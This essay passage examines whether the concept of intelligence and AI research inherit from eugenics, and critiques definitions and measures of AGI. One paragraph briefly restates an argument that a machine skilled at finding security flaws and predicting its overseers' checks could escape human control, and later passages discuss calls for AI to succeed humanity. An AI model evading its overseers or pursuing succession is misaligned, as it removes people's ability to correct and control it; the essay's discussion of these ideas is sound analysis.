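The correlation coefficient, r, is the average of the products of people's standardized scores on two measurements. A man who is 2 standard deviations above average in height and 1.5 above in arm length contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to that average. The calculation doesn't depend on whether it is good to be tall. A eugenicist and an opponent of eugenics who use the same data will get the same r. Brigham's critics used the relationship between recruits' scores and their states' schools as evidence against him. People can misuse a correlation by choosing poor measurements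 or confusing it with a cause, but they can correct those mistakes without giving up the formula.

The concept of intelligence is more like correlation in some claims and more like feeble-mindedness in others. Spearman's finding that scores on different mental tests are correlated would still hold if everyone stopped using the word "intelligence". Goddard's statement that "the intelligent group" must plan for the masses would be harder to defend without the word, because it depends on readers assuming that people with high scores are also wise and well-meaning. Judging the claims separately makes more sense than keeping or abandoning the concept as a whole.

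### The restatement test

One way to test a claim about intelligence is to replace the word "intelligence" with the ability the speaker means and see whether the argument still works. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a similar method in 2011 for finding out whether a dispute is only about words.

If we replace "intelligent" with a description of what intelligence tests contain, "Intelligent children do better at school" becomes "Children who do well on tests of vocabulary, number series and shape puzzles get better marks", which is less elegant but still true and useful. "The most intelligent people should govern" becomes "The people who are best at vocabulary, number series and shape puzzles should govern", which obviously needs more premises to support it. The original sounded better because "intelligent" could mean having a high test score in the evidence and having good political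 judgement in the conclusion.

Some worrying claims about AI pass the test. "A more intelligent machine could escape human control" might become "A machine that is better than people at finding security flaws and predicting what its overseers will check could escape human control." Those abilities directly affect whether people could contain the machine, so the argument passes, although its premises may be false. But the claim that such a machine would deserve to rule people fails for the same reason as the claim about test scores.

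A speaker can also pass the test too easily. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test, a remark that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite in discussing whether intelligence testing is circular. Someone who sticks to Boring's definition can replace "intelligent" with "high-scoring" in any sentence, but then has to show separately why anyone should care about the scores.

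The test's main limit is that somebody has to choose which abilities to name, and that choice may reflect the old values. Sepúlveda could have dropped every reference to talent and simply said that the Spanish had writing and the Mexicans did not. His claim would have been more precise, but it would still have counted writing and ignored craftsmanship. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly criticize lists of tasks for AI that leave out physical work, because leaving it out treats mental work as more important. Alexandrova likewise objects that Nagel's conditionals left someone to pick the definition.

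She recommends checking whether a finding holds under rival definitions, and this works for restatements too. Who wrote a list of abilities matters mainly when a conclusion follows from some reasonable lists but not others. Lewis Terman could have made either sex score higher on average by changing his mix of questions, so a claim about which sex is more intelligent would fail this check.

Where definitions conflict, Alexandrova wants researchers to deliberate with the people the measure affects. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public how to measure national well-being, and settled on a mixture that included happiness, life expectancy and education. A similar exercise for a school test might involve parents, teachers and former pupils of special classes. Alexandrova admits that these consultations are expensive and may not work. They are also only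 as fair as the people taking part, and many American voters in the 1920s would probably have approved of Terman's choices.

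## Whether artificial intelligence descends from eugenics

Some critics think that artificial intelligence descends from eugenics. The boldest statement of this view is Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026. Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line between AI* summarises the film's argument as a chain from Karl Pearson to William Shockley to John McCarthy. Pearson spent much of his life trying to measure racial differences. Shockley, who co-invented the transistor and taught engineering at Stanford, believed that Black people were genetically less intelligent. McCarthy was the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence". According to anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*, the film also claims that the whole field of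 statistics was constructed to justify White supremacy.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a narrower claim, about AGI rather than all AI. In the abstract, they trace the thinking behind much of the pursuit of AGI to "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are overlapping movements with large ambitions for humanity's future. Transhumanism, the oldest movement in their argument, is the view that people should use technology to radically enhance their bodies and minds.

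The claim that artificial intelligence descends from eugenics could mean that AI researchers use mathematics that eugenicists invented, that they worked at the same university as eugenicists, that they adopted eugenicists' aims, or that some of them support eugenics now. A bad origin doesn't make a belief false, so it matters what AI took from eugenics, and adopting eugenicists' aims is more worrying than using their mathematics.

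### Statistical methods

The mathematical link is the best documented. In machine learning, a program adjusts a set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples it has seen, and several standard tools for this came from eugenicists. In 1901 Pearson described what statisticians now call principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. In 1936 Ronald Fisher, another statistician and eugenicist, published a method for sorting things into classes in the *Annals of Eugenics*. He demonstrated it on petal and sepal measurements from 150 irises, which machine learning teachers still give to beginners.

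But the idea of fitting numbers to data is older than eugenics. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805 to help astronomers calculate the orbits of comets. Augustin-Louis Cauchy, also working on astronomy, described gradient descent in 1847. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, learn by versions of this method. The program measures its error, calculates which small change to each number would reduce the error fastest, makes those changes and repeats. Galton and Pearson contributed a great deal to statistics, often for eugenic reasons, but the film is wrong if it implies that the field began with them.

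Pearson's racism also does not explain why AI systems discriminate today. Veatch told anlen and Cizek that she started the project after trying Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which produced racial stereotypes. When she asked for women standing in a coffee shop, the women wore less clothing with each attempt. The most likely cause is the model's training data. A program with entirely different mathematics would probably have learned the same stereotypes from the same videos, and engineers can measure and reduce these stereotypes without knowing about Pearson.

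The history is more relevant when an institution uses a program to score people. A bank that predicts who will repay a loan, or a court that predicts who will reoffend, does something quite similar to what the early testers did. It faces the same question of whether a prediction justifies the treatment that follows.

### The perceptron and intelligence testing

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli thinks artificial intelligence's connection with intelligence testing goes beyond shared methods. *The Automation of General Intelligence* (Pasquinelli, 2023) traces the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s, to the statistical methods that psychologists used to measure intelligence. The most important of these methods is Spearman's factor analysis. In 1912, Spearman and his colleague Bernard Hart imagined a day when the state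 might require a minimum score for voting and for having children.

Rosenblatt knew these methods. For his doctorate he analysed students' answers to a long personality questionnaire, and he built a special-purpose computer to help with the calculations. A perceptron also resembles factor analysis in that both give weights to measurements. To detect whether a picture shows a square, for example, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold.

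They differ in how they find their weights. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs with weights of 0.2 and 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5. A picture of a square produces inputs of 1 and 0, so the total is 0.2 and the perceptron wrongly outputs no. Rosenblatt's rule then adds the inputs to the weights, which become 1.2 and 0.6. Given the same picture again, the perceptron gets a total of 1.2 and outputs yes. When the perceptron wrongly outputs yes, the rule subtracts the inputs instead.

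Factor analysis has no such correction, because it derives its weights from the correlations among scores and has no right answers to learn from. Yet learning from errors was the part of the perceptron that mattered most to later neural networks. Rosenblatt drew on other sources for his ideas on learning, including the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that connections between brain cells strengthen with use. Dobson (2024) adds the animal research of Eleanor Gibson, a psychologist who also worked at Cornell. Rosenblatt (1962) complained that people confused his programme with "artificial intelligence" projects, when he was mainly trying to understand natural intelligence.

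Psychometrics probably helped Rosenblatt think of perception as a statistical problem, but calling the perceptron an automated version of factor analysis goes too far. Pasquinelli's other writing traces AI to more varied sources. *AI as a Measure of Human Intelligence* starts its account of the path to AI with the American mathematician Claude Shannon. *From Algorithmic Thinking to Thinking Machines* describes a history of competing models of intelligence, some based on logic and others on statistical modelling.

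Much of the history of artificial intelligence had little to do with ranking people. In 1948 Shannon studied how well one can predict the next letter or word of a text from the ones before it, and language models still learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Norbert Wiener developed cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, after working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns by predicting a pilot's movements. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program in the mid-1950s that proved theorems in logic. Around the same time Richard Bellman, who worked on planning problems in operations research, found a way to break a long series of decisions into smaller problems. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, relies on his equations. The military funding behind much of this work could be criticized, but on grounds separate from eugenics.

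### Terman, Shockley and Stanford

Stanford has a eugenic past. Lewis Terman developed his IQ test there, and his son Frederick, as dean of engineering, encouraged graduates to start technology companies nearby. Frederick Terman also helped bring Shockley to the area in the 1950s. As a boy, Shockley had taken Lewis Terman's test for a study of gifted children but scored too low to be included. He won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1956, and from the mid-1960s he campaigned about the supposed genetic decline of humanity. In *Ghost in the Machine*, a review of the film, Gibson (2026) mentions Shockley's 1970 remarks on the subject. Shockley proposed paying people with low IQs to be sterilised, with larger payments for lower scores.

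The last step of the film's chain gets the dates backwards. Engadget calls McCarthy a Stanford researcher and writes that Shockley's thinking "could have had an influence" on him. But McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where he was teaching. He joined the Stanford faculty in 1962, before Shockley began his public campaign about race and intelligence. The proposal, which McCarthy wrote with Shannon and two others, suggested that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and did not compare groups of people.

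Shockley influenced Silicon Valley mainly by driving people away. In 1957 eight of his employees, who disliked how he ran his company, left to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel. According to Engadget, the film holds that as a Stanford professor he also fostered a culture that favoured White men. He may have done, but engineering schools across the country had few women or Black students at the time, so his effect is hard to judge without evidence about the admissions and appointments he influenced. Even a strong case against Stanford would not cover AI as a whole, since researchers developed much of it elsewhere, including at Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh and Toronto.

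### Julian Huxley and transhumanism

Gebru and Torres focus more on ideas than on places, and their case about ideas is stronger. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, in which he wrote that the human species could transcend itself. According to an essay from the University of Fribourg, he promoted eugenics even after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru, Torres says that transhumanism arose when eugenicists who hoped to breed the best possible human beings began to ask why they shouldn't create a superior species instead. Torres calls early transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025).

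Modern transhumanists helped start the companies that now pursue AGI. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI with a 2007 book, also wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, about a future in which people merge with machines and spread through space. Gebru said that reading him convinced her the link was direct. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence starts to increase rapidly. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited the transhumanist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI.

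The connection between these people and Huxley is much looser. His essay does not discuss thinking machines, and the ambition to build them did not depend on him. The Dartmouth proposal already aimed at machines with every feature of intelligence. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. Most later writing about superintelligence builds on this idea.

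Huxley's eugenics also differed from Goddard's or Brigham's. In 1935 he and the anthropologist Alfred Haddon published *We Europeans*, an attack on Nazi racial theory. Four years later he and other biologists, including the communist J. B. S. Haldane, signed a statement saying that nobody could fairly compare people's inherited worth until society gave them roughly equal opportunities. The signatories also wanted to end racial prejudice. Their politics show that a belief could come from eugenicists who weren't racists. But they still hoped to improve human heredity, so their opposition to racism doesn't rule out a eugenic past for transhumanism.

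Transhumanism would look quite different if it were traced to a different ancestor. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh defend a left-wing futurism in their reply *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (linked from Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*, 2025). Hughes, who has long called himself a technoprogressive, traces technoprogressives' support for a basic income to Thomas Paine, the Marquis de Condorcet and the early socialists. Amor Mundi's *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009) quotes the passage in order to criticise it. Condorcet is a particularly awkward case for Gebru and Torres because he predicted in the 1790s that medicine would extend human life without any fixed limit, yet he opposed slavery, argued that women should vote, and died almost thirty years before Galton was born.

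Besides tracing the ancestry of these movements, Gebru and Torres find the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists throughout them today, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper. Torres's examples include prominent longtermists who have cited Charles Murray with approval. In the most damaging example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later the author of *Superintelligence*, wrote in a 1996 email to a transhumanist mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than White people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and called the email disgusting. These examples show that racist ideas about intelligence circulated among some founders of the movement, but it would take a survey to find out how common such ideas are among people who work on AGI.

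Critics also object to treating the movements as one bundle. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* complains that the acronym lets people blame anyone who holds one of these beliefs for the worst views of anyone else in the bundle. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the term helps outsiders notice assumptions common in Silicon Valley. But Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements.

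Gebru and Torres concede this last point, but claim that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though many of the people building it don't hold them. That would have been plausible in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously and a handful of believers could decide whether an AGI company existed. It is less plausible today, because the largest technology companies expect to make money from AI and governments compete over it. The race would probably continue even if every transhumanist gave up on AGI.

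### Replacing humanity with machines

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, extends the charge to people who want machines to succeed human beings. Early eugenicists wanted some groups of people to dominate others, whereas these "digital eugenicists", as Torres calls them, want to do away with biology altogether, either by copying human minds onto computers or by building AI systems that replace us.

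The word "eugenics" seems a poor fit for the first of these plans. Altman once joined the waiting list of a company that hoped to preserve customers' brains for later copying, but he was deciding about his own brain. Torres's main objection to the plan is a good one, but it has nothing to do with eugenics. It is that the copy would be somebody else, so the customer would be dead.

The second plan is closer, because its supporters think a more capable kind of being should replace a less capable one. Torres writes that it has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, but gives fairly thin evidence for this. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. The market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco in 2025 on AI as a "worthy successor" to humankind. Thiel, whom Torres discusses at length, hesitated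 when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, then said yes and added that he would rather keep his body.

Some leading researchers have defended the view more openly. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children in *Mind Children* (1988), and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should accept and plan for succession by AI. Not everyone in the TESCREAL bundle agrees. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, so he and Sutton disagree on the central question of whether people should accept succession by AI.

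The claim that greater ability would entitle machines to replace us is a more extreme form of the claim that it gives a right to rule. Las Casas's reply, that greater wisdom gives nobody the right to compel others, still works against it. Eugenicists ignored that principle too, but one can object to replacing humanity without first deciding whether that counts as eugenics.

### Embryo selection and its investors

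The most direct connection between AI and eugenics today is financial. Several companies offer to test embryos from fertility treatment and rank them by predicted traits. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics, which is backed by Thiel's investment firm Founders Fund, began selling a service that includes predicting IQ. Altman invested in an earlier company, Genomic Prediction, which for a time offered to flag embryos at high risk of very low intelligence. Bostrom has also written about the subject. In 2014 he and Carl Shulman published a paper on how much embryo selection could raise intelligence, and his book *Superintelligence* treats embryo selection as one possible route to minds better than ours.

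The likely gains are small. Suppose that a genetic score accounts for 5% of the variation in IQ. Its standard deviation in the population is then 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 IQ points. Embryos from the same two parents differ less than strangers do, so among them it is about 3.4 / √2, or 2.4 points. The highest of five embryos will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above their mean, which gives parents an expected gain of

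1.16 × 2.4 ≈ 2.8 IQ points

over choosing at random. Ehud Karavani and colleagues reached a similar figure, about 2.5 points, in 2019. A score that accounted for 20% of the variation would double the gain. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that another company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling couples to expect more than six points. Such scores often work less well for comparing siblings than for comparing strangers, and less well for families without European ancestry, so many parents would gain less than the calculation suggests.

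Defenders distinguish this from the eugenics of the past because parents choose it. Nobody sterilises them, and no official decides whether they may have children, as one did for Carrie Buck. This is an important moral difference, but eugenics was never only coercive. Galton hoped to encourage able people to marry young, and American fairs in the 1920s gave medals to families who volunteered to have their heredity judged. Coercion was the worst thing about eugenics, but its absence doesn't settle whether it is good to rank possible children by intelligence.

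In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says there are good arguments that "liberal eugenics", which leaves the decision to individuals, would restrict freedom in practice. Parents who declined embryo testing might be blamed if their child struggled at school, and richer families could afford more embryos to choose from. These are predictions, and a government could address both problems, for example by paying for treatment or by banning selection for IQ while allowing it for serious disease. Britain already limits embryo testing to serious medical conditions.

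The investments show that some powerful people in AI want more intelligence in both machines and children, but not that either project came from the other. The two can have opposite purposes. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described people in Berkeley who support selecting embryos for intelligence because they fear AI and hope a smarter generation will work out how to control it.

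## What definitions of AGI take from intelligence testing

To decide what would count as artificial general intelligence, some researchers have adapted psychologists' intelligence tests, while others have kept only the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. OpenAI's definition, which refers to economically valuable work, uses neither the tests nor that idea.

### A human test battery for machines

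*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows the most from intelligence testing. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a hierarchy of mental abilities that psychologists derived by factor analysis of people's test scores and that most major IQ tests now follow. The paper turns the model's broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

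| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only these two models, although companies had released much stronger ones.

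A model based on human test scores can only pick out abilities in which people differ. Psychologists leave out questions that every adult can answer because they don't help rank people, but a machine may well fail those questions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore include questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. They also give long-term memory far more weight than an IQ test does. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, scored 112 on an IQ test two years later.

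GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights largely determine how close GPT-5 seems to AGI. It would score 100% if only reading and mathematics counted, and 0% if only memory storage counted. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their equal weights are one reasonable choice among many. They also borrow Arthur Jensen's comparison of overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, and say that the weakest part limits the whole. Adding up the points conflicts with this comparison, because an AI with no long-term memory could still score 90%, while an engine without a fuel pump produces no power. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that such a score would be misleading and recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores.

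Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the total by averaging the domain scores in several ways that penalize weak domains more and more heavily. Combining the results gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. One of these averages, the geometric mean, is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero would reduce it to zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number. If that number is a millionth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 16%, but if it were a thousandth, the mean would be about 31%. Fourati is right that a machine's mathematical ability shouldn't make up for an inability to remember, but the new total depends on choices at least as arbitrary as those behind the old one.

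### Gottfredson's definition

Other AI researchers borrowed a verbal definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994. The American social scientist Linda Gottfredson drafted it during the dispute over *The Bell Curve* because she thought journalists were misreporting what intelligence researchers believed. She asked 131 researchers to sign its list of 25 conclusions, and 52 did. The statement defined intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. It also said that IQ tests measure this capability well, that the average IQ of Black Americans was about 85, and that genes might be part of the reason.

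The signatories included Raymond Cattell and John Carroll, two of the three psychologists after whom the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model is named. Cattell, a eugenicist, predicted in 1937 that Britain's average intelligence would fall because less intelligent parents were having more children, but when he tested children in the same city twice, thirteen years apart, the average rose slightly. His failed prediction is evidence against his eugenics but not against the model, which depends on correlations that other researchers can check.

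Gottfredson's definition reached AI research through at least two publications. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter included it in a collection of about 70 definitions of intelligence published in 2007. In March 2023 a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck used it as the framework for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete form of AGI. The team judged the model weak at planning and unable to keep learning from experience. After critics pointed out other claims in the 1994 statement that the definition came from, the team removed the citation from a later version of the paper.

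The definition mostly passes the restatement test because it already names the abilities it means. Someone who had never heard of *The Bell Curve* might write much the same list. The phrase "a very general mental capability" is more questionable because it implies that one underlying power produces the listed abilities. That was the disputed claim about g, and readers who take the definition for a neutral consensus accept that claim without noticing.

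### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, human or not. They boiled their collection down to a single sentence, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned the sentence into mathematics. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards, such as a game. The intelligence of an agent π is

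Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

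The formula contains no vocabulary questions and makes no reference to schooling or human beings. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and this can change which agent comes out ahead. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a bargaining game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.3 in the game, and agent B earns 0.4 and 0.8. In one programming language, the maze takes 2 bits and the game takes 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16:

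A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 1/16 ≈ 0.24

B: 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.15

A second language happens to have a built-in command for bargaining, so the game takes 2 bits and the maze takes 4:

A: 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.3 × 1/4 ≈ 0.13

B: 0.4 × 1/16 + 0.8 × 1/4 ≈ 0.23

A is the more intelligent agent in the first language and B in the second, although neither has changed.

Mathematicians often ignore this kind of dependence, since a translator program of fixed length can convert one language into another, and its length hardly matters when the programs are long. But in this measure the length is in an exponent, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, some choice of language brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. In such a language, the simplest environment punishes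 an agent forever as soon as it departs from that strategy. An agent that always does nothing could then score as almost perfectly intelligent. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

Most people would reject such a contrived language, and a researcher can avoid the problem in practice by choosing an ordinary one and stating the choice. Legg and Joel Veness did this in 2011 when they built the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a test that approximates the formula with randomly generated programs in one very small language. The test is usable, but how much each environment matters depends on the researcher's choice of language as well as on the formula.

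### Economic definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which requires no theory of the mind. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had similarly proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, later proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

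The charter's definition is better than the profit figure, since it at least requires breadth. But it leaves out what people do without pay, such as raising their own children. Its standard also changes with the economy. If machines translated documents for almost nothing, translation would make up a much smaller part of the economy, and mastering it would count for less towards AGI than before.

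### The values in a definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI includes decisions like these about what is worth doing or building. Some are easy to see, such as OpenAI's reference to economic value. Others look technical, such as the usual practice of testing one model at a time. People solve many of their hardest problems together, however, and Bostrom counts firms and whole countries as possible intelligences. Whether a definition covers groups can affect how recent systems are judged. In September 2026, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. OpenAI said that an internal model had generated the proposed proof and that the weaker GPT-6 Astra had then formalised and verified it. AGI Society does not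 credit Astra with the stronger model's work, but a definition that covered groups could credit the two models together.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are most critical of what they call the instrumentality thesis, the assumption that intelligence is only skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. On this view, a machine that turned the world into paperclips could be extremely intelligent. They suggest that intelligence might also include working out which goals are worth pursuing, and that people might want machines that can disagree with the goals their designers set.

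They are right that this is a choice, but the narrower meaning has an advantage they don't discuss. The Greeks counted self-control as part of reason, and Goddard meant his readers to assume that people with high scores were also wise. Someone who uses "intelligent" only for skill at reaching goals can call a machine extremely intelligent and still say that nobody should trust it with power. This makes it harder to defend the claim that intelligence confers a right to rule. Adding good judgement about goals to the definition would bring back some of the old ambiguity.

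*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the shared term hides such disagreements, so researchers and the public think they agree on a goal when they don't. The term's vagueness also makes claims about AGI hard to refute, and lets developers rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence among the proposals that present a choice of values as a technical matter. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals and let more kinds of people help choose them. If the field does need one shared goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings". That aim is admirable but even vaguer than AGI, and almost any company could claim to be pursuing it already.

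### The case for declaring a measure openly

A measure can depend on value judgments and still be useful if the people who design it state their choices. No fact about poverty requires a government to set the poverty line at 60% of median income, but once the line is fixed there, anyone can check whether poverty has risen. "Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, takes a similar approach. It proposes a common language that separates how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that one language may not suit every purpose, since the best scale for comparing models may not be the best for judging their dangers. This is a reason to have several measures whose underlying choices are stated, rather than none.

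The company Artificial Analysis publishes an "Intelligence Index" for language models. In October 2026, its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed nine tests in four groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general) and fourteen older evaluations as "legacy". The meaning of the score depends on which tests are selected, as it did when Terman balanced questions between boys and girls, but here anyone can read the list. The word "intelligence" in the title still implies more than the nine tests support.

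In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality instead, as average performance over a wide range of tasks together with how that performance falls as the tasks get harder. They found that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as a test of intelligence, had only a limited correlation with which models people preferred to use. Measuring generality doesn't require assuming that a hidden trait produces the scores, but researchers still have to decide how much weight each task gets when they choose which tasks to sample and how often.

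Openness about definitions matters most when money or law depends on whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, then applies them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychometric profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources published in 2024 and 2025, so newer evidence could change these results. The paper's more lasting proposal is to ask of any definition who wrote it, who gains from a particular answer, and who may certify or revise it. These questions matter because a company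 that would profit from announcing AGI should not be the only judge of whether it has been achieved.

### The village idiot, Einstein and machine IQ

Much discussion of AI assumes a single scale of intelligence without defining one. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people picture the village idiot at one end of the scale and Einstein at the other, but that the two would be almost at the same point on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. Bostrom used this comparison in *Superintelligence* to suggest that an AI that reached the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's soon afterwards.

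Galton divided humanity into grades, whereas Yudkowsky's picture makes the differences among people look tiny, so it doesn't help anyone justify ruling over others. The prediction has had mixed success, because the distance between the idiot and Einstein depends on the task. It did well in mathematics. GPT-4 earned 4 of the 10 points for school and early university mathematics in 2023, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The prediction did worse in chess, where a program was entering amateur tournaments in 1967 but no computer beat the world champion in a match until thirty years later.

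Some executives describe AI in terms of IQ. In 2017 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, predicted a computer chip with an IQ of 10,000 within thirty years. In 2025 Sam Altman said that AI seemed to gain about one standard deviation of IQ a year, though he called this "a vibe or spiritual answer" and not scientifically accurate. An IQ score only gives a person's position among other people, so neither statement fits it. If scores followed the normal curve exactly, the highest of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. At Altman's rate, a system that started at 100 would pass that score in its seventh year. Son's chip would be 660 standard deviations above the average, a position that would require a larger population than could ever exist.

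The usual justification for the tests also does not apply to machines. Children pick up most words from limited experience, so a large vocabulary is a sign that a child learns quickly. A dictionary contains more words than any child knows, but it does not learn. Psychologists found out what IQ scores predict by following people through school and work, and they would need similar evidence for machines.

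### A general factor in language models

In a 2024 study, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for something like g in AI by analysing the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They found a strong general factor: models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or merely achievement, as when a pupil scores higher because they have studied more.

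The finding is real but less surprising than it sounds. If a psychologist gave a dozen tests to children aged four to sixteen, the scores would correlate strongly because the older children would do better at everything. The models similarly ranged from small to large, and developers usually train larger models with more data and computing power. Many public models are also modified copies of a few originals, so the 591 models are not independent cases. Thomson's overlapping elements would also produce such correlations. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that factor analysis cannot identify the cause of the correlations in machines any more than in people.

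Still, the correlations make a single score more informative than critics sometimes acknowledge. A language model that beats another on most written tests will probably beat it on the next one. Such predictions are much less reliable when comparing a language model with a person or a robot.

### Whether intelligence fits on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject altogether the idea that intelligence can be measured along a single line. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. But they see no way to sort and weight the countless possible goals and environments that isn't arbitrary. If one formula gives a system a score of 3.56, another equally plausible formula would give it a very different score. Choosing tasks that matter to people doesn't solve this,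 because it makes human habits the standard, and it would be just as fair to use dolphins' habits and give humans a lower score for failing to communicate by echolocation.

They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. They conclude that an absurd mistake doesn't prove that a chatbot lacks general intelligence, any more than falling for an optical illusion proves that a person does, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove that a machine has broad abilities.

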